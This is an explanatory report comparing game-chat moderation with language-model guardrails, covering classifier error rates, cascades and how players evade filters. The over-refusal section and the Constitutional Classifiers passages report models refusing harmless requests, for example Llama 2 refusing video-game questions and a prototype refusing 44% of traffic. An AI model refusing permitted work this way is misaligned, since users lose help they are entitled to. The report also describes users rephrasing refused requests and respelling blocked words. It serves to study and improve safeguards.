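### Newer models and the limits of agreement

Ubisoft has since replaced its separate models for each game with a single one. *Unified Game Moderation* (2025) describes how the model receives extra tokens that identify the game, so it can judge the same line differently in two games. In use, it finds an average of 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a penalty. It scored 45% on its English benchmark in macro F1, which combines precision and recall and weights every class equally. This is much lower than the 2023 scores, partly because harmless lines no longer dominate the average.

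Large language models recognise tone better than small classifiers. In *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025), GPT-4 judged 91.0% of messages correctly without any training examples, and it handled sarcasm that simpler methods missed. But it took more than a second per message and cost about 2,600 times as much as the cheapest method. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compares detectors on social media posts about otome games, romance games aimed mainly at women. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool did poorly, and language models did substantially better.

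Better models may soon be limited by how well people agree on what is toxic. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used the language model Phi-4 to label about 20 million messages from the streaming site Twitch, showing it the ten seconds of chat before each message. It classed 2.4% as toxic. Three game researchers also labelled 100 of the messages, and agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. The researchers' agreement averaged 0.55 with one another and 0.53 with the model. The same method reached an F1 score of 94.5% on a standard test of general English without any surrounding conversation.

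In 31% of the cases where the people and the model disagreed about the type of abuse, the model's label was "bullying" and the people's was "profanity". This was the most common disagreement, and it was about whether a harsh word had a target. If experienced players can't tell from the chat, developers have no correct label to train a filter on.

### Timing, apologies and praise in League of Legends

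Abuse has signs other than harsh words. Kwak and Blackburn (2014), in *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game*, studied 590,311 cases from the Tribunal, a system in which League of Legends players judged others accused of bad behaviour. The cases covered more than two million matches. For comparison, they used the players on the opposing team in matches where none of those players had reported the accused, and called them "typical players".

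Toxic and typical players used much the same vocabulary, sharing 867 of their 1,000 most frequent words. Only toxic players used some misspellings of "fucking", but the word itself was common in both groups, so a filter that blocked it would have blocked messages from many typical players.

The groups differed more in when they talked. Typical players wrote relatively more at the start of a match, when people exchange greetings and plans, and again at the end, when they type "gg" for "good game". Toxic players started more quietly, then wrote more than typical players until the last stage. Of 252 two-word phrases that were among the most frequent for toxic players but not for typical players, 209 peaked late in the match. One that peaked early was "ill feed", which contains no rude word but announces that the player will damage their own team by dying on purpose to make the opponents stronger.

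Toxic players also stopped using certain words. Kwak and Blackburn recorded when each common word last appeared among the 30 words a group used most. "Sorry" and the smiley dropped off the toxic players' list almost at once but stayed on the typical players' list to the end. Later, toxic players also stopped using "gj" (good job) and words for coordinating the team. Kwak and Blackburn suggest that a system could use chat alone to detect when a player turns toxic, though it would have to allow for trash talk, which many players regard as part of competition.

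Some of these differences may reflect which team was winning. Kwak and Blackburn think most verbal abuse is a response to losing. If so, the typical players, who were all on the other team, were often winning and had more reason to send smileys. Kwak and Blackburn also appear to count accused players as toxic whatever the verdict.

### Over-refusal

Language models can also refuse a harmless request because it contains a harsh word, which is called over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test for it, contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. It also has 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible, so that killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. Both sets are necessary because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the harmless questions. Those questions fall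 into ten types, including words with two meanings ("a can of coke"), figures of speech ("killing time") and violence in safe settings such as video games.

The researchers read every answer and separated full refusals from partial ones, which included both an objection and some help. They tested two of the models both with and without standing instructions, called a system prompt, that stressed safety.

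| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with safety instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, without | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Questions made harmless by their setting, such as a video game, drew the most refusals. Llama 2 with its instructions fully refused 24 of these 25 questions and partly refused the other. Asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, a shooting game, it declined to advise on harming anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply shows that the model refused even though it had detected the game setting. Without the instructions, it explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their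 partner at checkers.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, which means that a model has learned to rely too heavily on particular words. If "kill" appeared almost only in harmful requests during safety training, the model would learn to refuse requests containing the word. They could not check this because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data. If they are right, part of the cause is the same as in game chat, where filters also give more weight to a word than to how it is used. But a chat filter that receives only "kill him" lacks the information to judge the phrase. Llama 2 had the information it needed in the question and gave it too little weight, which better training can correct.

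Guardrails in 2026 make far fewer such mistakes. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, compare several on XSTest. Their percentages translate into these approximate counts:

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged, of 250 | Harmful prompts missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 40 |
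| Llama Guard 4 | 17 | 45 |
| ARBITER | 12 | 6 |
| LR-Guard | 10 | 9 |

ARBITER writes out the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then the most plausible harmful one, and picks the one that fits better. LR-Guard learned this procedure from ARBITER but runs it in the model's internal numbers instead of in text, which made it about 19 times faster on one prompt at a time. This addresses the cause directly, because the guardrail has to work out an innocent reading of "kill" before it classifies the prompt.

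The counts record how a guardrail classified each prompt, not whether a chatbot refused it, so they do not show exactly how far the field has come since Llama 2. XSTest is also small and public, and all its questions are single English sentences. Röttger and colleagues say that it can reveal a model's weaknesses, but that a pass does not prove general strength.

Wrongful blocking is much worse when questions include images. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) added a matching image to each harmless XSTest question and tested five existing guardrail set-ups on two models that accept images. The set-ups wrongly blocked 71% to 100% of the questions.

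Making a model refuse more often, like lowering a guardrail's threshold, also blocks more harmless prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, adjusted the internal activity of three models to make them refuse more. Refusals of harmless prompts rose in parallel, whichever of eleven types of refusal the adjustment was derived from.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

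One way to avoid guessing what a user means is to judge the model's answer instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI moved to this approach with GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the question read like an engineering exercise, OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full. When it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused, although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give specific figures even for the engineering version, but pointed to safety standards and offered other help.

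The training method gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), and rewards the model with their product:

r = h × s

A detailed and dangerous answer might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score h = 0.6 and s = 1. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest of the three, so the model learns to prefer it. A refusal that offers useful alternatives also counts as helpful.

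To separate the effect of this training from other improvements in GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one to give safe answers. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-answer model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-answer model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%, so the gain was mostly in helpfulness. By OpenAI's automatic grading, the new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though the unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

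Other developers have taken similar approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives. Li and Zhan built a guardrail, OutGuard, that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether the reply will be harmful. It is meant not to intervene when the model would refuse or give a warning by itself. On their main test it wrongly blocked fewer than 8% of safe replies, but on the XSTest questions with pictures it blocked 58% with one model and 63% with the other. Those rates are better than the other guardrails', but still so high that OutGuard is hardly usable for such questions.

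### Insults and usable information

In game chat, the harm an insult does usually depends on the relation between the speaker and the target. "You're trash" may amuse a friend and drive a stranger out of the game, and it hurts nobody if it has no target. The text alone is therefore seldom enough to judge an insult. It is often enough to judge a recipe in a language model's answer, because the harm there often depends on what the reader can do with the information. A working recipe for a poison is just as usable if it is worded politely, comes with a warning and is intended for a chemistry student.

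Filtering insults requires knowing who is speaking to whom, while filtering dangerous information requires estimating how much the text would help someone do harm. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing uses the second test, under the name "meaningful facilitation". The test is whether an answer would make harmful action materially easier, for example through step-by-step instructions or help with troubleshooting. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms but may not give detailed guidance. Detail matters much less for insults, since two words can be enough to insult someone.

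The two kinds of harm don't divide exactly between game chat and language models. Players also post other people's home addresses, which are usable information whatever the tone of the message. Ubisoft's annotators counted such posts as threats. Language models write insults on request and hold long personal conversations, in which a cruel remark can hurt the user directly. Experience from filtering game chat applies quite closely to these cases.

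### Does more context help a guardrail as much?

Context settles what words mean in a prompt, as it does in chat, and when models over-refuse XSTest questions, it is largely because they fail to use that context. Context can also reveal a user's purpose. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user has said "I want to blow up this building," the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to others. Exchange classifiers read the prompt along with the reply because some replies look innocent on their own.

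In a chatbot conversation, however, the context comes mostly from the person who wants the answer. ToxBuster uses other players' lines and labels from the game, and a player who insults a stranger cannot easily make the stranger laugh along. A chatbot user can simply type that the question is for a novel. For this reason, Röttger and colleagues suggest accepting some refusals of harmless questions about fiction, since a model might otherwise follow the most malicious instructions as long as they take place "in a video game".

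Instructions can do the same harm even when the context is honest. A real novelist might publish them, or someone else might see them. Context can also make a guardrail less sensitive to the reply. Lenin and colleagues found that their guardrail had largely learned to score the prompt.

Text length probably matters too. Lines of game chat are so short that the history may contain most of the evidence. When Yang and colleagues tested ToxBuster on news site comments, which averaged 55 words, adding history and labels raised its scores by only about one point. The annotators had not considered context, so their annotations may have hidden some of the benefit. A model's answer is typically longer still, and usually shows on its own whether it contains working instructions.

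More context should help guardrails understand a request and notice a bad purpose, but it is a weaker reason to release information that is dangerous in itself. In game chat, a friendly history between players can show that an apparent insult is a joke. For a dangerous recipe, the nearest equivalent would be evidence that the user can't simply type, such as a verified employer or the account's past record.

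## How small error rates add up at large volume

Even a filter that reads context well makes some mistakes, and at large volume a small error rate produces many of them. If Roblox wrongly blocked 1% of its 6.1 billion daily chat messages, it would block 61 million harmless messages a day. Roblox reported 97.8 million daily users in early 2025, so the average user would lose about two harmless messages every three days.

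Multiplying an error rate by the volume gives the number of mistakes, but not the chance that a given flag is correct. That chance also depends on how common violations are. When violations are very rare, most of a filter's flags are wrong even if its error rates are low.

### From error rates to precision

Let r be a filter's recall, f its false positive rate and p the share of messages that break the rules. Of N messages, Np are violations, and the filter flags rNp of them. The other N(1 − p) messages are acceptable, and the filter wrongly flags fN(1 − p) of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels out N and leaves

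precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million messages, of which one in a thousand breaks the rules.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. If one message in ten broke the rules, the same filter would have a precision of 91%. As a rule of thumb, about half the flags are correct when the false positive rate equals the share of messages that break the rules. To reach that point here, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

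Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not show this. The filter in the table is 99.0% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

Precision can also look higher in tests than in real use, because developers usually test on data with many more violations than real traffic. Roblox (2025) released a classifier for personal information, such as phone numbers and social media names. On the company's own English test set, it had a recall of 98% at a false positive rate of 1%, and its best F1 score was 94%. If these figures belong to the same threshold, about 9% of the test set must have been violations, and the precision was about 91%. On traffic with one violation per thousand messages, the formula gives a precision of about 9%.

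Published figures on how much platforms flag differ widely. Xbox checked 14.8 billion pieces of content in 2025 and found that 2.5% broke its rules, according to GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report*. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) reports a far lower share for voice chat in the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. Its data covered the game's first month and counted each player in each match as one case. ToxMod, the software that monitored the English voice chat, flagged 0.037% of the 207 million cases, or about one in 2,700.

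Even figures for a single platform can differ widely. Roblox says its systems detected violations in as little as 0.01% of what users uploaded between February and December 2024. But Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues found masked text in 4.3% of the chat lines they recorded for the Arizona audit, *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). Roblox's figure also covers images and audio, and the recordings come from only four games, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400 times. Perhaps Roblox does not count every masked phrase as a violation.

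None of these figures equals p, because flagged content includes false positives and leaves out misses. But they limit how high the false positive rate could be, since a filter's mistaken flags can't exceed its total flags. ToxMod flagged about 77,000 cases in all. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would have flagged about two million by mistake.

### Moving the threshold

The table shows what moving the threshold might do for an imaginary classifier on the same million messages.

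| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | 4% | 970 | 39,960 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |
| 0.97 | 40% | 0.01% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 loses 200 correct flags and avoids about 9,000 wrong ones. The next step loses another 300 correct flags and avoids only 900 wrong ones. The best threshold depends on what the game does after a flag. A precision of 41% may be tolerable if the game only masks a word, but if it bans the player, even 80% precision means that one ban in five is a mistake.

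A developer can always raise a classifier's recall by accepting more false positives, so a recall figure says little without a false positive rate. Roblox reports the recall of its voice chat classifier at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, so the gains below came from better scores rather than a lower threshold. *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (Roblox, 2025) reports that recall on English speech rose from 30.9% to 59.1%. The next version reached 61% across all its languages, weighted by how much users speak each one (Roblox, 2026).

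Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype, designed to stop as many attacks as possible, had far too many false positives and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

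### Cascades

A cascade reduces the trade-off by checking doubtful cases a second time. Suppose a low-compute classifier screens the same million messages with a threshold low enough to give 99% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 990 violations and 49,950 acceptable messages. If the game blocked every flagged message, 98% of the blocks would be mistakes.

Instead, the system passes the 50,940 flagged messages to a more expensive classifier. Suppose this classifier flags 95% of the violations it receives and 2% of the acceptable messages. That leaves about 940 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, for an overall recall of 94% and a precision of 48%. A false positive in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the message by itself, so the first stage can flag generously. If the expensive classifier costs 100 times as much per message as the cheap one, running both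 stages costs about 6% as much as running the expensive classifier on every message.

The second stage's flags are also more likely to be correct, because about one in 51 of the messages it receives is a violation, compared with one in 1,000 of all messages.

Cascades have two weaknesses. The ten violations that the first classifier missed never reach the second, so overall recall cannot exceed that of the first stage. The two classifiers may also make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on the same examples. The first classifier has already misjudged every acceptable message that reaches the second stage, so a developer cannot calculate the combined error rate by multiplying two rates measured separately on ordinary traffic.

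Human moderators can be the last stage of filtering. Xbox (2026) describes AI tools that spot potential problems quickly and human moderators who concentrate on the most complicated ones. The tools' precision determines how much of the moderators' time goes to harmless messages.

A first stage can choose which players to monitor without reading the chat. Morrier and colleagues tested an algorithm that selects players before each Call of Duty match, using information such as their skill, recent reports against them and whether they are playing with friends. By monitoring 30% of the cases, it would have caught 72% of the toxic behaviour that ToxMod found. A rule based on whether the player had offended before would have caught 48%.

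Kaushik and colleagues found that a small number of users wrote most of the masked messages in their recordings. They suggest using players' history to save a slower but better model for players whose messages the filter has already masked many times. The Call of Duty data covered only a game's first month, when few players had much of a record, so history may be more useful later.

### Roblox's filter and Constitutional Classifiers++

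Two cascades described in 2026, one for game chat and one for a language model, differ in what they escalate. Roblox's three-part text filter uses its very large models only when the small specialised ones are uncertain about a message. Roblox says the large models are too slow for live chat and that their misjudgements often increase false positives.

According to Microsoft's *GDC 2024* (2024), a game chat filter that checks messages before delivery has about 50 milliseconds to decide, and a popular game may send it 5,000 requests a second. Roblox's text filters handle more than 750,000 requests a second.

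The first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a linear probe. As Claude writes each token, the probe computes a score by multiplying Claude's activations by learned weights and adding up the results. This adds almost no computation because Claude already computes the activations to write the token. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

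Checking every token gives a filter many chances to make a mistake within a single reply. If each token of a harmless 500-token reply had an independent 0.01% chance of setting off the filter, about 5% of such replies would set it off. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word is not enough to trigger it. When the averaged score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

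The combination works well partly because the two components make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more with each other than the probe's scores agreed with a separate classifier's, so combining the probe with a classifier helped more than combining two classifiers.

| | Roblox's text filter | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Rules and small specialised models | Probe on Claude's activations |
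| What it escalates | Messages on which the small models are uncertain | Exchanges that look suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic |
| Second stage | Very large models | Larger classifier, whose score the system combines with the probe's |
| Published result | Twentyfold drop in missed sharing or soliciting of personal information | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| Who measured it, and on what | Roblox, in its own experiments | Anthropic, on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

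Escalating uncertain messages affects false positives differently from escalating suspicious ones. If one of Roblox's small models confidently flags a harmless message, the large model never checks it. In Anthropic's system, a second stage checks every exchange that the probe finds suspicious, though a very high probe score can still outweigh the second result. Both systems miss violations that the first stage confidently classifies as harmless.

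Roblox's twentyfold improvement is hard to translate into recall because Roblox does not give the starting point. The new filter would miss 2% of these messages if the old one had missed 40%, but 0.5% if the old one had missed 10%. Roblox also does not give the false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless messages the filter now blocks. Kaushik and colleagues made their recordings in 2024 and 2025, before this change, so the recordings do not show how the new filter performs.

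Anthropic's figures are more detailed but easy to misread. Sharma and colleagues found that the January 2025 system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so chance could have changed the figure considerably. A year later, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries in a test where it ran in the background and didn't refuse anything.

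This looks like an almost eightfold improvement, but the two measurements used different traffic, models, thresholds and rules about what to block. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison gives these figures:

| System | Share of production queries refused | Computing cost, relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150% |
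| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

By these figures, refusals fell by about a third from the older design, and the final system refused somewhat more than the two before it. Its main advantage is that it uses less compute, though it also resists attacks better. The 2025 system had added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In the cascade of two separate classifiers, the smaller one read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier accounted for about 77% of the guardrail's compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute removed most of that load, and the resulting system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

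A system that flags only 0.05% of queries can still have low precision. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system caught every such attempt, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic has not published the share of such attempts, so the actual precision is unknown.

### Who reports a miss

Measuring recall requires knowing how many violations the filter missed. In games, much of this knowledge comes from player reports, since someone who has just read an insult has a reason to report it. Roblox describes its users as extending its moderation team by tens of millions of people.

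Player reports are poor labels on their own. Only 9.6% of the 39 million reports Xbox received in 2025 led to action. But reports are useful for finding misses, because players can usually report a message only after the filter has let it through. Ubisoft used reports similarly when it compared ToxBuster's flags with the players others had reported.

Xbox's figures show how much an estimate of recall depends on people's willingness to report. Its systems found 368 million violations without a report, and reports led to action in another 3.7 million cases. If those 3.7 million cases were all the misses, recall would be 368 / (368 + 3.7), or 99%. If players reported only one miss in ten, there would be 37 million misses and recall would be 91%. If they reported one in a hundred, it would be 50%. These estimates are rough because some of the 368 million may be false positives and some reports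 may concern conduct the software does not check.

In general, if a filter catches C violations, misses M, and people report a share s of the misses, then

measured recall = C / (C + sM)

As s approaches zero, measured recall approaches 100%, however many violations the filter misses.

For the harms that language model guardrails mainly target, s is probably very small. A user who gets help making a poison wanted that help, so they don't report it. The people the poison might hurt never see the conversation. If a guardrail missed half of these requests and one in a hundred of those misses was discovered, its measured recall would be 99%.

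Unreported errors can also distort how a developer sets the threshold. In a game, misses and false positives both annoy someone who may complain. Chatbot users complain when a harmless question is refused, but not when they get a dangerous answer. A developer who relied on complaints would keep finding reasons to loosen the guardrail.

Some game chat has the same problem. Users often share phone numbers willingly, perhaps because they are becoming friends, and Microsoft points out that children who are victims of grooming often believe they are in a real relationship. Game companies have therefore had to look for misses that nobody reports. Roblox, for example, collects conversations from users whom the filter blocked once but not the next time, since they may have found a wording that gets through. An AI company could do the same with users who rephrase a refused request until they get an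 answer.

Reading a random sample avoids the dependence on reports but takes a lot of work when violations are rare. In the million-message example, the 989,110 messages that the filter let through contain 100 violations, so reviewers would have to read about 99,000 of them to find ten violations.

Companies also run new filters without letting them act, as Anthropic did. Roblox did this with a system that flags whole game servers, and human reviewers judged whether each flag was justified, according to Khaleej Times' *How safe is 'Roblox' for kids?*. This method is good for finding false positives because reviewers have a short list to check. Roblox needed other evidence, including abuse reports, to find what the system missed.

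Developers can also create the violations themselves. Anthropic gives a language model written rules about harmful and harmless content and has it produce examples of both, so the labels are known from the start. It also pays people to attack the system and report what works. These methods do not depend on readers complaining, but they measure recall only on the kinds of requests somebody thought to include.

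A high score on one test set doesn't guarantee a high score on another. The first version of Roblox's classifier for personal information had an F1 score of 94% on the earlier English test, but it scored 63% on a newer one, according to the notes Roblox published with the second version. For the newer test, Roblox gave the first version only the target user's messages and not the rest of the conversation, which may explain part of the drop.

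### Rare and severe harm

An average over all violations mostly reflects the common ones. In 2025, Xbox sent 1,254 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, about one for every 12 million pieces of content it checked. If each report concerned one message, a filter that missed all 1,254 but caught the other 368 million violations would still have a recall of 99.9997%.

Lowering the threshold for everything is not a practical way to find such cases. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 1.5 million wrong flags on Xbox's volume, or nearly 1,200 for each of the 1,254 reports. Grooming is also hard to recognise in single lines, which may look harmless or even kind. Roblox therefore has a separate system, Sentinel, that looks for early signs of danger to children. Nearly 70% of the cases Roblox detected in the year to 7 August 2026 came from this early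 detection, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. That figure covers only detected cases, so it doesn't show how many the company missed.

Severe harm can justify a much lower threshold for one category. Let P be the probability that a text is a violation, m the cost of missing a violation and w the cost of a wrong flag. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting the text through is higher than that of flagging it:

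Pm > (1 − P)w, or equivalently P > w / (w + m)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the filter should flag anything more likely than not to be a violation. If a miss is 999 times as bad, it should flag anything with a probability above 0.1%. For its newest classifier for personal information, Roblox recommends a threshold of 0.60 for asking for such information, 0.55 for giving it and 0.10 for directing someone to another platform. The last threshold may be low because moving a child to a less protected service is dangerous, or it may be low just because the model gives this category lower scores.

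Misses add up differently for a language model. Every insult in game chat hurts somebody, so halving the misses roughly halves the harm. Someone who wants to make a weapon may need only one complete set of instructions. A guardrail that blocks 99 of this person's attempts and lets the hundredth through has a recall of 99% and may have prevented nothing. For such harms, measuring how much effort a determined attacker needs is more informative. Anthropic's paid attackers try to find this out.

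This reasoning can also justify too much refusal, because nobody knows very precisely how much harm a missed weapons request does, and a large enough guess for m would support refusing almost any question about chemistry. The prototype that refused 44% of traffic is an example of such over-refusal. A fixed limit on false positives, like the ones Sharma and colleagues used, prevents this, though choosing the limit still requires judging how much inconvenience the protection is worth.

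### Who gets the false positives

A low average can also hide a high rate for some users. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 0.05% of all queries, everyone asks equally many questions, and 1% of users receive half of the wrong flags. The guardrail then wrongly flags 2.5% of those users' queries, fifty times the average. One of them who asks twenty questions a day would get a wrong refusal every two days on average, while most other users would rarely see one.

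Anthropic's tests suggest that scientists are such a group. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The early safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were an extreme case, diverting almost every biology question to a weaker model.

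Some concentration of false positives among chemists is hard to avoid, because people who want help with a chemical weapon also ask about chemistry. A guardrail that treated chemists' questions like requests for cooking recipes would miss more of the dangerous ones. That is a reason to measure the false positive rate for chemists separately, since an average across all users would hide it.

Misses can be just as uneven. Roblox's 98% detection rate for personal information applies to English, and it still lacks effective tools for moderating Arabic chat, according to *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026).

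A guardrail's overall false positive rate can fall without helping the users it wrongly refuses most often. If a chatbot's traffic doubled because new users asked for recipes, and the guardrail flagged none of those requests, the rate would halve, but chemists would get as many wrong refusals as before.

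## How people get around filters, and what it costs them

Developers usually test a filter on messages that people wrote without the filter in mind. Once it starts blocking their messages, people can respell a word, split it over two lines, invent a new one or continue the conversation somewhere else. Each workaround takes some effort, if only a few seconds, and how well the filter keeps working depends largely on whether people gain enough to make that effort worthwhile.

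### Harmless words and movable furniture

Disney's consultants faced this problem in 1996, before Disney had an online world to filter. Randy Farmer, who had helped build some of the first online worlds, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). Disney asked his company, Electric Communities, for advice on HercWorld, a possible online game for children linked to the film *Hercules*. Farmer already believed that text filters could not stop children from upsetting one another, and asked how Disney would decide whether a message was a problem. Disney answered, "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed." The consultants replied that HercWorld could not have chat, because moderating it to that standard would cost far too much.

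Somebody on Disney's side suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager rejected the idea, having already tried it on KA-Worlds, a project to connect sick children in hospitals. The KA-Worlds team had spent several weeks on menus that let children assemble sentences from basic grammar and nouns such as cars and animals. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to try the menus had made a dirty joke about a long-necked giraffe and a fluffy white bunny.

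A stricter word list would not have prevented the joke, because every word in the joke was harmless on its own. Checking whole sentences in advance would have been impractical, because even fifty nouns and fifty verbs make 125,000 sentences of the form noun, verb, noun (50 × 50 × 50).

After dropping chat from HercWorld, which Disney never built, the planners considered other activities. One designer proposed letting children push Roman columns and blocks around to solve puzzles and make buildings. Farmer objected that children would use the blocks to spell swear words or phone numbers, and jokingly named this "Block-Chat".

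Later Disney products avoided the sentence builder's weakness by offering only complete sentences. Electric Communities, by then under another name, built a small chat world of this kind for pre-teen viewers of Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes. Disney ran it for about six months. Toontown's SpeedChat followed in 2002. It could adapt a sentence to the player's situation, for example by completing "I need to find" with the items the player was looking for, but players could not combine words themselves.

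Toontown allowed free chat between two players who had exchanged a secret code. Disney intended children to print out their codes, with a parent's permission, and hand them to friends on the playground. Strangers who met in the game were supposed to have no way to exchange codes, because SpeedChat had no sentence for it.

Then Toontown gave players houses with furniture. A player would invite a stranger home and show them a code that unlocked free typing, one character at a time. To show a 4, the host arranged the furniture or picture frames in its shape. The visitor wrote it down and chose "Okay" from the menu, and the host made the next character. Once the visitor entered the full code, the two could type to each other freely.

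A player can send a message through anything they can vary and another player can see. A choice among n options carries log₂ n bits, so each phrase chosen from a menu of 64 carries 6 bits. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so six phrases would be enough to send one. But the players would first have to agree on how the phrases stood for digits, and two strangers could not do that through the menu. Players who arranged furniture into the shapes of digits did not need to agree on a code, because everyone already recognizes digits.

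SpeedChat probably still prevented a lot of abuse. Passing a code took time and two willing players, so someone who only wanted to insult a stranger had little reason to bother. Farmer's conclusion in Habitat Chronicles that "By hook, or by crook, customers will always find a way to connect" is about people who want to talk to each other.

### Why blocklists fall behind respelling

Most chat filters leave players much more freedom than SpeedChat did, and many players use it to respell blocked words. Take a banned word of four letters, and suppose that players can write each letter in four recognisable ways (an s could be s, 5, $ or z). They can also put a full stop, or nothing, in each of the three gaps between the letters. The number of possible spellings is

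4^4 × 2^3 = 256 × 8 = 2,048

A six-letter word would have 4^6 × 2^5 = 131,072 variants. If the gaps could also hold a space, a hyphen or an underscore, even the four-letter word would have 32,000.

Nobody can maintain such a list by hand, so developers normalise the text instead. Twelve substitutions (three for each letter) and a rule that deletes separators reduce all 2,048 spellings to one. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a detector for abuse in game chat that still begins with such substitutions.

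Normalisation causes false matches in innocent text and also misses some respellings. If a filter always converts 1 to i, it catches "k1ll" as "kill" but misses "ki11", which becomes "kiii". The filter could try every letter that a character might stand for, but it would then have more strings to check and produce more false matches.

Players don't need to know which spellings the filter recognises. They can try one, see whether hash marks appear, and try another. If the filter recognises a share c of all spellings and a player picks at random, the average number of attempts until one gets through is

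1 / (1 − c)

A player needs an average of 10 attempts to find a spelling that gets through if the filter recognises 90% of spellings, and 100 if it recognises 99%. Typing ten variants takes a minute or so, and other players can copy the one that works. A player who needs a hundred will probably give up, or find that the target has left the game.

Kaushik and colleagues saw this kind of trial and error in Roblox chat. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users, each with at least seven masked messages, to see what the users wrote after the filter masked something. Most often, users split the message over several consecutive lines. Some reordered the sentence or spelled out a number after the filter had masked the digits. One user, unable to name the chat service Discord, tried "DSC", then described it as an app that starts with "disco" and ends with "rd".

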